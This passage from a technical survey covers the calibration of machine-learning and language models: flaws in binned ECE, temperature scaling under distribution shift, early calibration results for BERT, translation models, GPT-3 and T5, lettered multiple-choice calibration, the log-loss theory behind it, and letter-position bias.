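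ECE can differ greatly from this distance. In an example adapted from their paper, a model gives half its answers at confidence 0.49, all wrong, and half at 0.51, all right. Changing every confidence to 0.50 would make the model perfectly calibrated, so the distance is 0.01. Without binning, ECE is 0.49, because each confidence is 0.49 away from the accuracy of the answers given at that confidence. With ten equal-width bins, ECE is still 0.49 because a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups. With 15 bins, both groups fall into the middle bin and ECE is zero. Both bin counts are common in published work.

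Błasiok and colleagues show that adding the bin width to the binned ECE gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration. Replacing every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy produces a perfectly calibrated model. Each confidence moves by at most the bin width to reach the bin's average confidence, and then by the gap between that average and the bin's accuracy. The bound is loose. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, temperature scaling reduced the 15-bin ECE to 1.26%, which guarantees only that the distance is at most 7.9%, even before allowing for sampling noise.

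They recommend two other measures. Interval calibration error is the lowest value of binned ECE plus bin width over all ways of drawing the bins. The other compares every pair of answers and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. Both determine the distance only roughly, because no measure that uses just confidences and outcomes can always distinguish a distance of order 0.01 from one of order 0.1. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly when the inputs are used as well is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm probably doesn't exist, although efficient approximations do. It also proves that the number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

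### A fitted temperature on changed data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how a fitted temperature performs when new inputs differ from the examples used to fit it. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted $T$ on ordinary validation images, and measured ECE on test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each.

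They ran a similar test on 37 million records of online advertisements, using networks to predict clicks. To simulate change over time, they replaced some categorical features with random values. For comparison, they also trained ensembles, each of which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the altered versions of each dataset.

| Data | Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
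|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements | Uncorrected | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
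| | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On distorted images, a temperature fitted to undistorted ones was still better than none, but it helped less where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the median expected calibration error by 61% and the 75th percentile by 38%. On the advertising data it made all three quartiles worse. Ensembles did much better on distorted images but needed about ten times as much computation. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

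A single temperature can't keep a model calibrated when the difficulty of its inputs changes. For example, accuracy and average confidence might both be 0.90 after fitting, but blurring the images might lower accuracy to 0.60 and confidence only to 0.80. A higher $T$ would correct the model's confidence on the blurred images but make it underconfident on the clean ones. Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet that most models were slightly overconfident on clean images and needed higher temperatures as the distortion grew.

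The calibration of one family of models, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, seemed to improve under distortion. These models were underconfident on clean images, which offset the general drift towards overconfidence. Once temperature scaling on clean images had removed this underconfidence, their calibration got worse with distortion, as it did for the other families. A low ECE on changed data can therefore come from two errors that cancel.

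Ovadia and colleagues also trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts from ten others, so no available label was correct. Temperature scaling did little to make its predictions on these posts more uncertain.

### Newer image architectures

In 2017, larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested whether this trend had continued, using 180 image classifiers from 16 families. For their main comparison on ImageNet, they fitted temperatures on 10,000 images and computed ECE on another 40,000, with 100 equal-size bins.

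The trend did not continue across generations of models. Vision Transformers, which adapt an architecture designed for language, were among the most accurate and best calibrated models. So were MLP-Mixers, which use only fully connected layers. Both kept their advantage over older families after temperature scaling.

Within most families, however, larger models were still worse calibrated, though the pattern was weaker than in 2017. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. These differences in ECE are small enough for noise to matter. Each bin held 400 images, so even a perfectly calibrated bin at confidence 0.8 would have an expected gap of 0.016 between confidence and accuracy, although the gap would be much smaller in bins near certainty. On heavily distorted images,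 the larger models were better calibrated in most families.

Minderer and colleagues reached their explanation mostly by elimination. Model size couldn't account for the differences, because changing a ResNet's size never gave it the Vision Transformers' combination of accuracy and calibration. The amount of pretraining data didn't account for them either. The researchers compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and after temperature scaling the smallest ResNet had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

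That left architecture as the remaining explanation. The two best-calibrated families don't use convolutions, the small filters that older image networks slide across a picture, and Minderer and colleagues speculate that the spatial assumptions built into convolutions affect calibration. They did not test this by changing only the architecture, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the finding itself.

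### Reading an ECE figure

Anyone using a published ECE should check four things.

- The bins. Two ECE figures are comparable only if the experimenters used the same number and type of bins. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins reversed which of two models looked better calibrated, so a ranking should hold up under several bin counts.
- The sample size. A test with 500 questions in ten equal-size bins has 50 per bin, and an ECE of 0.04 may then be only noise. To estimate the noise directly, keep the model's confidences, mark each answer right or wrong at random with that probability, compute ECE, and repeat many times.
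- The probabilities and labels. Top-label ECE is enough for someone who will act only on the model's first choice, but other uses need a classwise measure. Where the labels are themselves probabilities, such as a radiologist's 70% confidence in a tumour, Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes comparing each bin's average confidence with its average label.
- A proper score, such as log loss or the Brier score, reported alongside ECE, because ECE ignores sharpness. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that Smooth ECE plots, which don't show sharpness either, made it much harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression.

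## First uses on language models, 2019 to 2021

Temperature scaling needs one logit per label, but a language model's logits are for tokens, and most answers are several tokens long. Researchers first had to turn the model into something like a classifier. Some gave it a new output layer that scores a few labels. Others treated each next token as a separate prediction, or listed the possible answers and compared the probabilities the model assigned to their text. The resulting ECE figures describe the models and question formats of the time, and later models and formats gave very different results.

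### Classification heads

BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained to fill in words missing from a passage, and are used to analyse text rather than generate it. To classify text with them, a developer adds a classification head, a small new layer that produces one logit per label, and then fine-tunes (trains further) the whole network on labelled examples. In SNLI, for instance, each example is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The model produces three logits and each pair has one correct label, so ECE and temperature scaling apply exactly as they do to image classifiers.

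Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both models on three tasks: SNLI, pairs of Quora questions that may be duplicates, and SWAG, where the model picks the most likely of four continuations. The out-of-domain tests were, respectively, MNLI (the SNLI task on other kinds of text), sentence pairs from Twitter, and HellaSWAG, a harder version of SWAG with options designed to mislead pretrained models. They fitted $T$ on in-domain data only. The table gives ECE in percent, computed with ten bins and averaged over five training runs.

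| Test data | BERT, uncorrected | BERT, temperature | BERT, label smoothing | RoBERTa, uncorrected | RoBERTa, temperature | RoBERTa, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| Quora | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI (out of domain) | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
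| Twitter (out of domain) | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG (out of domain) | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

The pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa were both well calibrated in domain before any correction. This was surprising because work in 2017 had linked larger networks to worse calibration, and each model has 110 million parameters. Desai and Durrett compared them with two older networks without this kind of pretraining, one with 382,000 parameters and one with 4 million. The smallest network had the lowest ECE on SNLI, 1.02%, but its ECE on HellaSWAG was 40.37%, more than three times RoBERTa's.

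A temperature fitted on in-domain data halved the calibration error on MNLI but barely reduced it on HellaSWAG. The best temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39 for the in-domain sets and between 2.77 and 3.61 for the Twitter and HellaSWAG data.

Label smoothing, which acts during training, did better than temperature scaling on HellaSWAG. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct label with 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 among the wrong labels, so the model learns to be less confident in all its predictions. RoBERTa was right on 82% of SWAG questions but only 42% of HellaSWAG questions, so lowering its confidence brought that confidence closer to its accuracy on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing made RoBERTa's calibration worse on all three in-domain tests and on MNLI.

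Some of the study's results are hard to reconcile. Fitting a temperature to the smoothed models raised their in-domain ECE in all six cases, although $T$ was meant to lower that error on data from the same source. The reported temperature for BERT on SWAG is 0.99, which is too close to 1 to explain the reported drop in ECE from 2.49% to 0.85%. Perhaps the temperatures and the averaged errors come from different runs.

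Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) later found limits to the good in-domain results. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, they reported that multilingual models were clearly miscalibrated on languages that have few resources or are very unlike English. Temperature scaling and label smoothing improved calibration, and a few examples in the target language often improved it substantially.

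### Translation, one token at a time

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tested six translation models. They gave each model a source sentence and the first part of a human translation, then checked whether its next token matched the human's. This makes each position a classification problem with every token in the vocabulary as a possible label. A token that differs from the human's counts as wrong even if it would begin an equally good translation. Their version of ECE includes the probability of every token in the vocabulary and weights each token by its probability, because translation software compares several possible tokens at each step.

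ECE ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%, and five of the six models were overconfident. In the top bin of the English–Vietnamese model, average confidence was 0.98 and accuracy was 0.82. The end-of-sentence token was calibrated much worse than the other tokens. When one English–German model gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended only 60% of the time.

A single temperature reduced ECE for the five overconfident models, from 9.8% to 3.8% for the Vietnamese model. The sixth model, a Transformer trained with label smoothing, was slightly underconfident, and its ECE rose from 2.9% to 5.4%. Kumar and Sarawagi then let the temperature vary with the token's probability and with how the model attended to the source sentence, and added a separate correction for the end marker. These changes brought ECE to between 1.7% and 3.5% for all six models.

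The fixed temperature also changed the translations, although it cannot change which class a classifier predicts. Suppose a model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "It's" 0.4. After "That's", it gives "awesome" 0.6, and after "It's", it gives "ok" 0.91. A search for the most probable sentence returns "It's ok", at $0.4 \times 0.91 = 0.364$, over "That's awesome", at 0.36. If the first-token probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the search would return "That's awesome", at 0.42, over "It's ok", at 0.27, even though the order of the first tokens is the same. In the experiments, a fixed temperature slightly lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, for five of the six models.

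### Scoring answers as strings

Large generative models such as GPT-3 can often do a task without fine-tuning. To get confidences from one, an experimenter can list the candidate answers and multiply the token probabilities of each. The product is the probability that the model writes that answer after the question. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1 because the model could also write other strings, so the experimenter divides each one by their sum to get confidences that add up to 1.

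This procedure has two weaknesses. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. An answer also scores low if there are more common ways to say the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a whirlpool bath, a puddle, a cup and a coffee cup. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model would be more likely to write "Bathtub", which is not an option.

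Suppose "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" together have a probability of 0.50, and the four options have the invented values below. The last three columns show the confidences under three scoring rules.

| Option | Tokens | Probability after the question | Probability without the question | By string probability | By per-token average | By ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 3 | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
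| Puddle | 2 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Coffee cup | 2 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Cup | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

When answers are scored by string probability, the model chooses "Puddle" with confidence 0.60, even though the model gave half of its probability to bathtubs. Temperature scaling can't correct this choice. At $T = 2$ the confidence in "Puddle" falls to 0.44, but "Puddle" still ranks first.

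The per-token average corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is $0.006^{1/3} \approx 0.18$ for "Whirlpool bath" and $0.012^{1/2} \approx 0.11$ for "Puddle". Holtzman and colleagues instead propose dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, but the question makes it 600 times more likely, compared with 60 times for "Puddle".

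On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the ratio raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%. It was the most accurate rule on most of the datasets tested. The per-token average was most accurate on HellaSWAG, at 77.2% compared with 53.5% for the ratio, and plain string probability was most accurate on an easy set of school science questions, at 73.5% compared with 63.3% for the ratio.

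These results concern accuracy. The same model's confidence in the same option can be 0.30, 0.56 or 0.88 depending on the scoring rule, which is a problem for calibration. Using the ratio does not ensure that the last value, 0.88, matches how often such answers are right.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that rival wordings cannot change the chosen option if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. They can still change the confidence. If two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, and other strings have the remaining 0.15, the first option stays ahead whatever those strings mean. Its confidence could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.70, depending on how much of the 0.15 belongs to it.

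### "Calibration" as the removal of label bias

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses "calibration" in a different sense. The paper studied prompts that show GPT-3 a few solved examples before the question. Small changes to these prompts greatly changed its accuracy. With one pair of film reviews as the examples, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 classified 88.5% of test reviews correctly, but only 51.3% when the order of the pair was reversed. The model tended to predict labels that were frequent in the prompt, near its end, or common in the pretraining text.

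To measure this bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They divided each label's probability on real reviews by its probability on "N/A". For a review with 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", this gives scores of $0.60/0.618 = 0.97$ and $0.40/0.382 = 1.05$, so the prediction changes to "Negative". On a 14-topic classification task with no examples in the prompt, the method raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 22.0% to 59.7%.

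Unlike temperature scaling, this method needs no labelled data, and it improves accuracy by changing predictions. Zhao and colleagues state in a footnote that their goal differs from matching confidence to accuracy. If a model assigned each label a probability of exactly 50% when given the input "N/A", their correction would not change its outputs, even if its confidence on real reviews were 99% and its accuracy 70%.

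The empty input can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that on tasks that compare two texts, replacing both texts with "N/A" makes the model more likely to say that one follows from the other, probably because the two texts are identical.

### T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) measured calibration in the usual sense, using the probabilities that models assigned to answer strings. Their main model was the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, which Google had pretrained to restore missing text. They also used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on a range of question-answering datasets. They listed the answer options in the input, computed the model's probability for the text of each option, and normalised these probabilities to sum to one. They left out questions with free-form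 answers because they found it hard to judge whether a paraphrase was correct.

Their ECE covers all the candidates, not only the top one, which makes the figures look lower. Suppose a model puts all its confidence on one of four options and is right 60% of the time. Its top-label ECE is 0.40. Over all candidates, a quarter have confidence 1 and accuracy 0.60, while three quarters have confidence 0 and are correct 13.3% of the time, so

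$$\text{ECE} = 0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.133 = 0.20.$$

Most of UnifiedQA's confidences were close to 0 or 1, so its top-label ECE on four-option questions was probably about twice the figure in the table. The second column of results is for MMLU, a harder test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model or remedy | ECE, multiple-choice datasets | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.231 | 0.248 |
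| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA, softmax training | 0.065 | 0.161 |
| UnifiedQA, margin training | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| Margin training and temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Margin training and decision trees | 0.055 | 0.088 |
| Margin training and paraphrases | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| Margin training and retrieved text | 0.051 | 0.130 |
| Margin training, temperature, paraphrases and retrieved text | 0.044 | 0.079 |

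The first two remedies train the model further by comparing the candidate answers with each other. Softmax training minimises log loss over the listed options alone, and margin training pushes the correct option's log-probability above each wrong one's by a set amount. This training can change the model's answers. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 at first gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00, but after the training it gave "photosynthesis" 0.83.

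Temperature scaling was the most effective single addition on both sets of questions and nearly halved the error on MMLU. Jiang and colleagues divided the log probability of each candidate's whole string by $T$. They fitted $T$ on one group of datasets and tested it on another. The fitted value of 1.35 was higher than the best value for the test datasets, 1.13, so the fully corrected model was underconfident.

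To account for rival wordings of the same answer, the experimenters paraphrased each option by translating it into German and back, then added up the probabilities of the different phrasings. In one example, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated" had 0.94. This improved ECE only modestly, perhaps because five machine-made paraphrases cover few of the ways to express an answer. Adding retrieved text, the opening of a relevant Wikipedia article, reduced ECE but also lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice datasets from 76.9% to 74.4%.

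On questions whose answer is a phrase from a given passage, the best method reduced ECE only from 0.114 to 0.103. These questions came without answer options, so the five phrases that the model scored highest served as the options.

Two smaller models, GPT-2 and BART, behaved similarly. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on question answering raised its accuracy from 27% to 41% but left its ECE at 0.24. Margin training and temperature scaling then lowered its ECE to 0.067. After the same steps, BART's ECE was 0.064.

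Larger models were better calibrated. UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.067 on the multiple-choice datasets, compared with 0.095 for the 3-billion version. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite in image classifiers. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) reports that a 2021 study by Dan and Roth also found smaller pretrained models more reliable. The evidence from this period therefore doesn't support a general rule about size.

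Researchers still compute confidence from whole strings, with uneven results. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) did so for 41 models that sorted users' requests by purpose. On 500 requests, ECE was 0.066 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.768 for the worst model, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

### GPT-3 on MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. For GPT-3, they compared the model's probabilities for the letters A to D instead of the full text of each answer, which removed differences in length and wording between the strings being compared.

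GPT-3 was poorly calibrated. Hendrycks and colleagues compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. Without solved examples in the prompt, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With five solved examples, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. Some confident errors were correct answers to a slightly different question. For example, when asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 answered 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence.

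Comparing averages hides errors that cancel within a subject, but small samples can exaggerate the gaps. Some subjects have only 100 test questions, so an accuracy of 44% has a standard error of 5 points, and chance alone could well produce a ten-point gap in one of the 57 subjects. The 24-point gap is too large to be chance, but the 14-point gap is weaker evidence of miscalibration. GPT-3's accuracy was also low, at 43.9% with solved examples and about 37.7% without them, compared with 25% for guessing.

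## Pretrained models on lettered multiple choice, from 2021

In 2020, GPT-3 was poorly calibrated on MMLU's lettered questions. From 2021, researchers tested newer pretrained models in much the same way and found many of them well calibrated without temperature scaling or other correction. This is the main evidence that a language model's own probabilities can serve as confidences, but the result depends heavily on how experimenters present the questions.

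### The format

A lettered prompt lists every option with a letter and ends with "Answer:". The confidence in each option is the probability of its letter, renormalised so that the option letters' probabilities add up to 1. Suppose B gets 0.20, A gets 0.02, C and D get 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.76 goes to other tokens. The confidence in B is then 0.20/0.24, or 0.83.

Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), gave the first promising calibration results on lettered multiple choice. With five solved examples in the prompt, it answered 60.0% of MMLU questions correctly, and its probabilities were calibrated. Three smaller Gopher-series models scored between 25.7% and 29.5%, little better than guessing.

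The brief Gopher result led Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic to compare several multiple-choice formats. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they argue that the prompt must list the options before the model answers. Otherwise the model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer.

BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 160 tasks, lists the options without letters by default, and the model has to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues found calibration worse in this format than with lettered options, although both show the model its options. Answering with a letter avoids differences in length and wording between the answers.

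### Tests on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, along with four other tests:

- MMLU, the exam already used for GPT-3 and Gopher.
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
- QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages.
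- LogiQA, a set of logic problems.

The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on all of them, including LogiQA, which language models find difficult. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case. It was typically good with no solved examples in the prompt and better with five. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain why this smaller model did better.

Kadavath and colleagues saw no clear relation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-Bench tasks. This suggests that good calibration was not just a result of easy questions, because the tasks with high accuracy would then have had the lowest ECE.

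The solved examples came from the test sets. On BIG-Bench they came from the same subtask as the question, and on MMLU from any subject. They showed the model typical questions from the same source with their correct letters, but not the answer to the question being asked. The five-example results therefore apply to a user who already has some similar labelled questions, which temperature scaling also requires.

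### "None of the above"

Renormalising over the letters assumes that one of the listed options is correct. Suppose that, before seeing any options, a model would give Charles Darwin a probability of 0.30, three other people 0.05 each, and everyone else 0.55 in total. If the four options are Darwin and those three people, renormalising raises Darwin's probability to 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. That is a reasonable confidence for an exam in which one option is always correct, but it is more than twice the model's confidence without that guarantee.

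Kadavath and colleagues removed part of this help by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". In the Darwin example, if the last option was one of the three other people, the new option (D) covers that person and everyone unlisted. Under the same beliefs, (D) would have a probability of 0.60 and rank first. The change can make a question ambiguous, but they judged that it worked for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

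Accuracy on MMLU fell substantially. The 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing "none of the above", and its calibration for option (D) became much worse than in the ordinary format. Five solved examples didn't fix the problem, and twenty did no better. The good results on ordinary questions therefore show that the models can compare specific options, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right. The team also tried true-or-false questions about single answers, the basis of a method called P(True). The largest model was well calibrated on these except at extreme probabilities, where it was overconfident.

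### How calibration develops during pretraining

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained every model on the same text in the same order and published 154 saved versions of each. This allowed Zhu and colleagues to vary size and training time separately. They measured top-label ECE with ten equal-width bins on three tasks:

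- Ordinary text. The model predicts the token at a random position in a passage. ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and size made little difference.
- Facts. The model predicts the first token of a name in text from Wikipedia. Both accuracy and calibration improved clearly with size.
- MMLU with five solved examples. Accuracy was only slightly better than guessing at every size, but ECE fell steadily as the models grew.

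Zhu and colleagues followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. On ordinary text, ECE dropped very early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy barely moved while calibration improved, until ECE rose at the last saved version. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause, but had no later versions to check.

The MMLU result is weak evidence that a model's confidence tracks whether its answers are right. As the Pythia models grew, their confidences fell into a lower and narrower range. A model whose top confidence averages 0.27, with every answer in the same bin, has an ECE of only 0.01 if it is right 26% of the time. The narrower range shows that the larger models were less overconfident, and Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that larger models are more aware of their limits. But nearly equal probabilities for four letters don't help distinguish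 right answers from wrong ones. Models that are both accurate and calibrated, such as Gopher, are much better evidence.

The researchers repeated the size comparison on four other model families. ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, though FLAN-T5 is instruction-tuned. The original LLaMA models did not always follow this pattern.

### Why minimising log loss should produce calibration

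A model can be well calibrated if no simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower its log loss. This condition is much weaker than minimising log loss, which only the true probabilities do, so it can explain good calibration in real models even though they never reach that minimum.

Suppose a model gives many answers at confidence 0.9 and 70% of them are right. Its average log loss on these answers is

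$$-0.7\ln 0.9 - 0.3\ln 0.1 \approx 0.76$$

nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. If it stated 0.7 instead, the loss would be

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61.$$

The change lowers the loss by about 0.15 nats per answer. It requires no new knowledge about the questions, because it only replaces one probability with another wherever the first appears. A model whose loss can't be lowered this way must be calibrated, even if it is far from the best possible predictor.

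Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for predictions with two outcomes and any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function of its output has a lower expected loss. If the event occurs with frequency $v$ among cases where the prediction is $v$, then $v$ already minimizes the expected loss, but if the frequency is different, predicting that frequency instead lowers the loss.

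A neural network can't represent every possible function, so they also prove a version for small, smooth adjustments. Let $f$ be the prediction and $y$ the outcome, 0 or 1. The smooth calibration error is

$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than its input. This measure differs from Smooth ECE, but it also avoids bins, and it closely tracks the distance from calibration. Let the gap $G$ be the largest reduction in expected squared error available from replacing $f$ with $f + \eta(f)$, where the result must stay between 0 and 1. Then

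$$\text{smCE}^2 \le G \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

In the example above, smCE is 0.2. Moving the prediction from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.21, so $G$ is 0.04, which equals the lower limit.

For log loss, the adjustment applies to the logit and may move it by at most 4. The corresponding lower bound is $2\,\text{smCE}^2 \le G$, so if no permitted adjustment reduces the loss by more than 0.005 nats, smCE is at most 0.05. With two outcomes, temperature scaling is a permitted adjustment if $T$ is at least 0.5 and no logit moves by more than 4. If temperature scaling within these limits would noticeably improve a model, the model has not met the condition.

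The condition can fail even when training succeeds completely. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve. In their data, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally likely, so the right prediction there is 0.5, but logistic regression gives a rising curve. Flattening the middle of the curve would lower the loss, but the model can't do that.

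Deep networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers can compute this kind of adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that training a network well will usually have already made any reduction in loss that is this easy to find. This fits the overconfident image classifiers of 2017, where an adjustment that would have lowered the loss on new images would not have lowered it on the training images. Many language models see most of their training text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text. Błasiok and colleagues call this link to real networks heuristic, because they have no proof that standard training reaches the required condition. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends the theory to training that penalises large parameters.

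### Why an exam may fall outside the theorem

The theorem covers predictions with two outcomes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Błasiok and colleagues expect the result to extend to more outcomes but have not proved that it does. Pretraining also differs from a lettered exam in three other ways.

First, good calibration on all text doesn't guarantee good calibration on exams, because the theorem guarantees calibration only on the distribution on which the loss is low. Suppose one token in a million in the training text is a letter that answers an exam question, and the model is overconfident on these letters as in the example above. Correcting the error would reduce the loss by 0.15 nats on each letter but by only 0.00000015 nats per token overall, too little to have a noticeable effect on training. The permitted adjustments also depend only on the predicted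 probability, so they can't correct exam letters without changing other tokens with the same probability in the same way.

The second is the target. Predicting the next words of a text is the same as answering correctly only to the extent that exam questions in the training text come with correct answers.

The third is the renormalisation. Pretraining adjusts probabilities across every token in the vocabulary, but the exam confidence comes from dividing the letters' probabilities by their total. If that total varies between questions, the exam confidence may be miscalibrated even when the original probabilities are calibrated.

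The theory therefore gives good reason to expect calibration on ordinary text, which Zhu and colleagues found in Pythia at every size, but calibration on MMLU has to be tested for each model and exam.

### Bias towards particular letters

Using letters removes the effects of wording but introduces a bias toward particular letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-30B, a pretrained model, 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct for 250 of them. It chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU as a whole was 53.1%. Moving every correct answer to A raised accuracy to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

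A model could be biased toward the letter A or toward whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and in another test removed them. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model, shuffling the letters left most of the bias, while removing them nearly eliminated it. Its bias therefore came mainly from the letters. Most of the 20 models tested followed this pattern, though LLaMA-30B still had a clear bias without letters. Removing letters usually lowered accuracy, so it isn't a practical fix.

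To correct the bias, they assume that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{option}).$$

They estimate the prior by rotating the options through the letters on a small share of the test questions, such as 5%, and then divide the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by it. Like the "N/A" correction for GPT-3's label bias, this doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

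Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy, but their product formula also shows how the bias could affect calibration. Take LLaMA-30B's four shares as a rough estimate of its prior, and suppose its debiased probability is 0.50 for one option and 0.167 for each of the others. If the favoured option is labelled A, its confidence is

$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.346}{0.50 \times 0.346 + 0.167 \times (0.273 + 0.223 + 0.158)} \approx 0.61.$$

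If it is labelled D, the same calculation gives 0.36. If such options are right half the time, the model is overconfident in A and underconfident in D, and a single temperature can't correct both. Pooling the letters can also hide these errors when they fall in the same bin, so a calibration check should test each letter separately.

Adding solved examples to the prompt doesn't reliably remove the bias. LLaMA-30B was biased against C with no examples and towards it with five. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D on exam questions about teaching, although its test could not separate the effect of the letter from the effect of its position as the last option.

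### Exam questions in the training text

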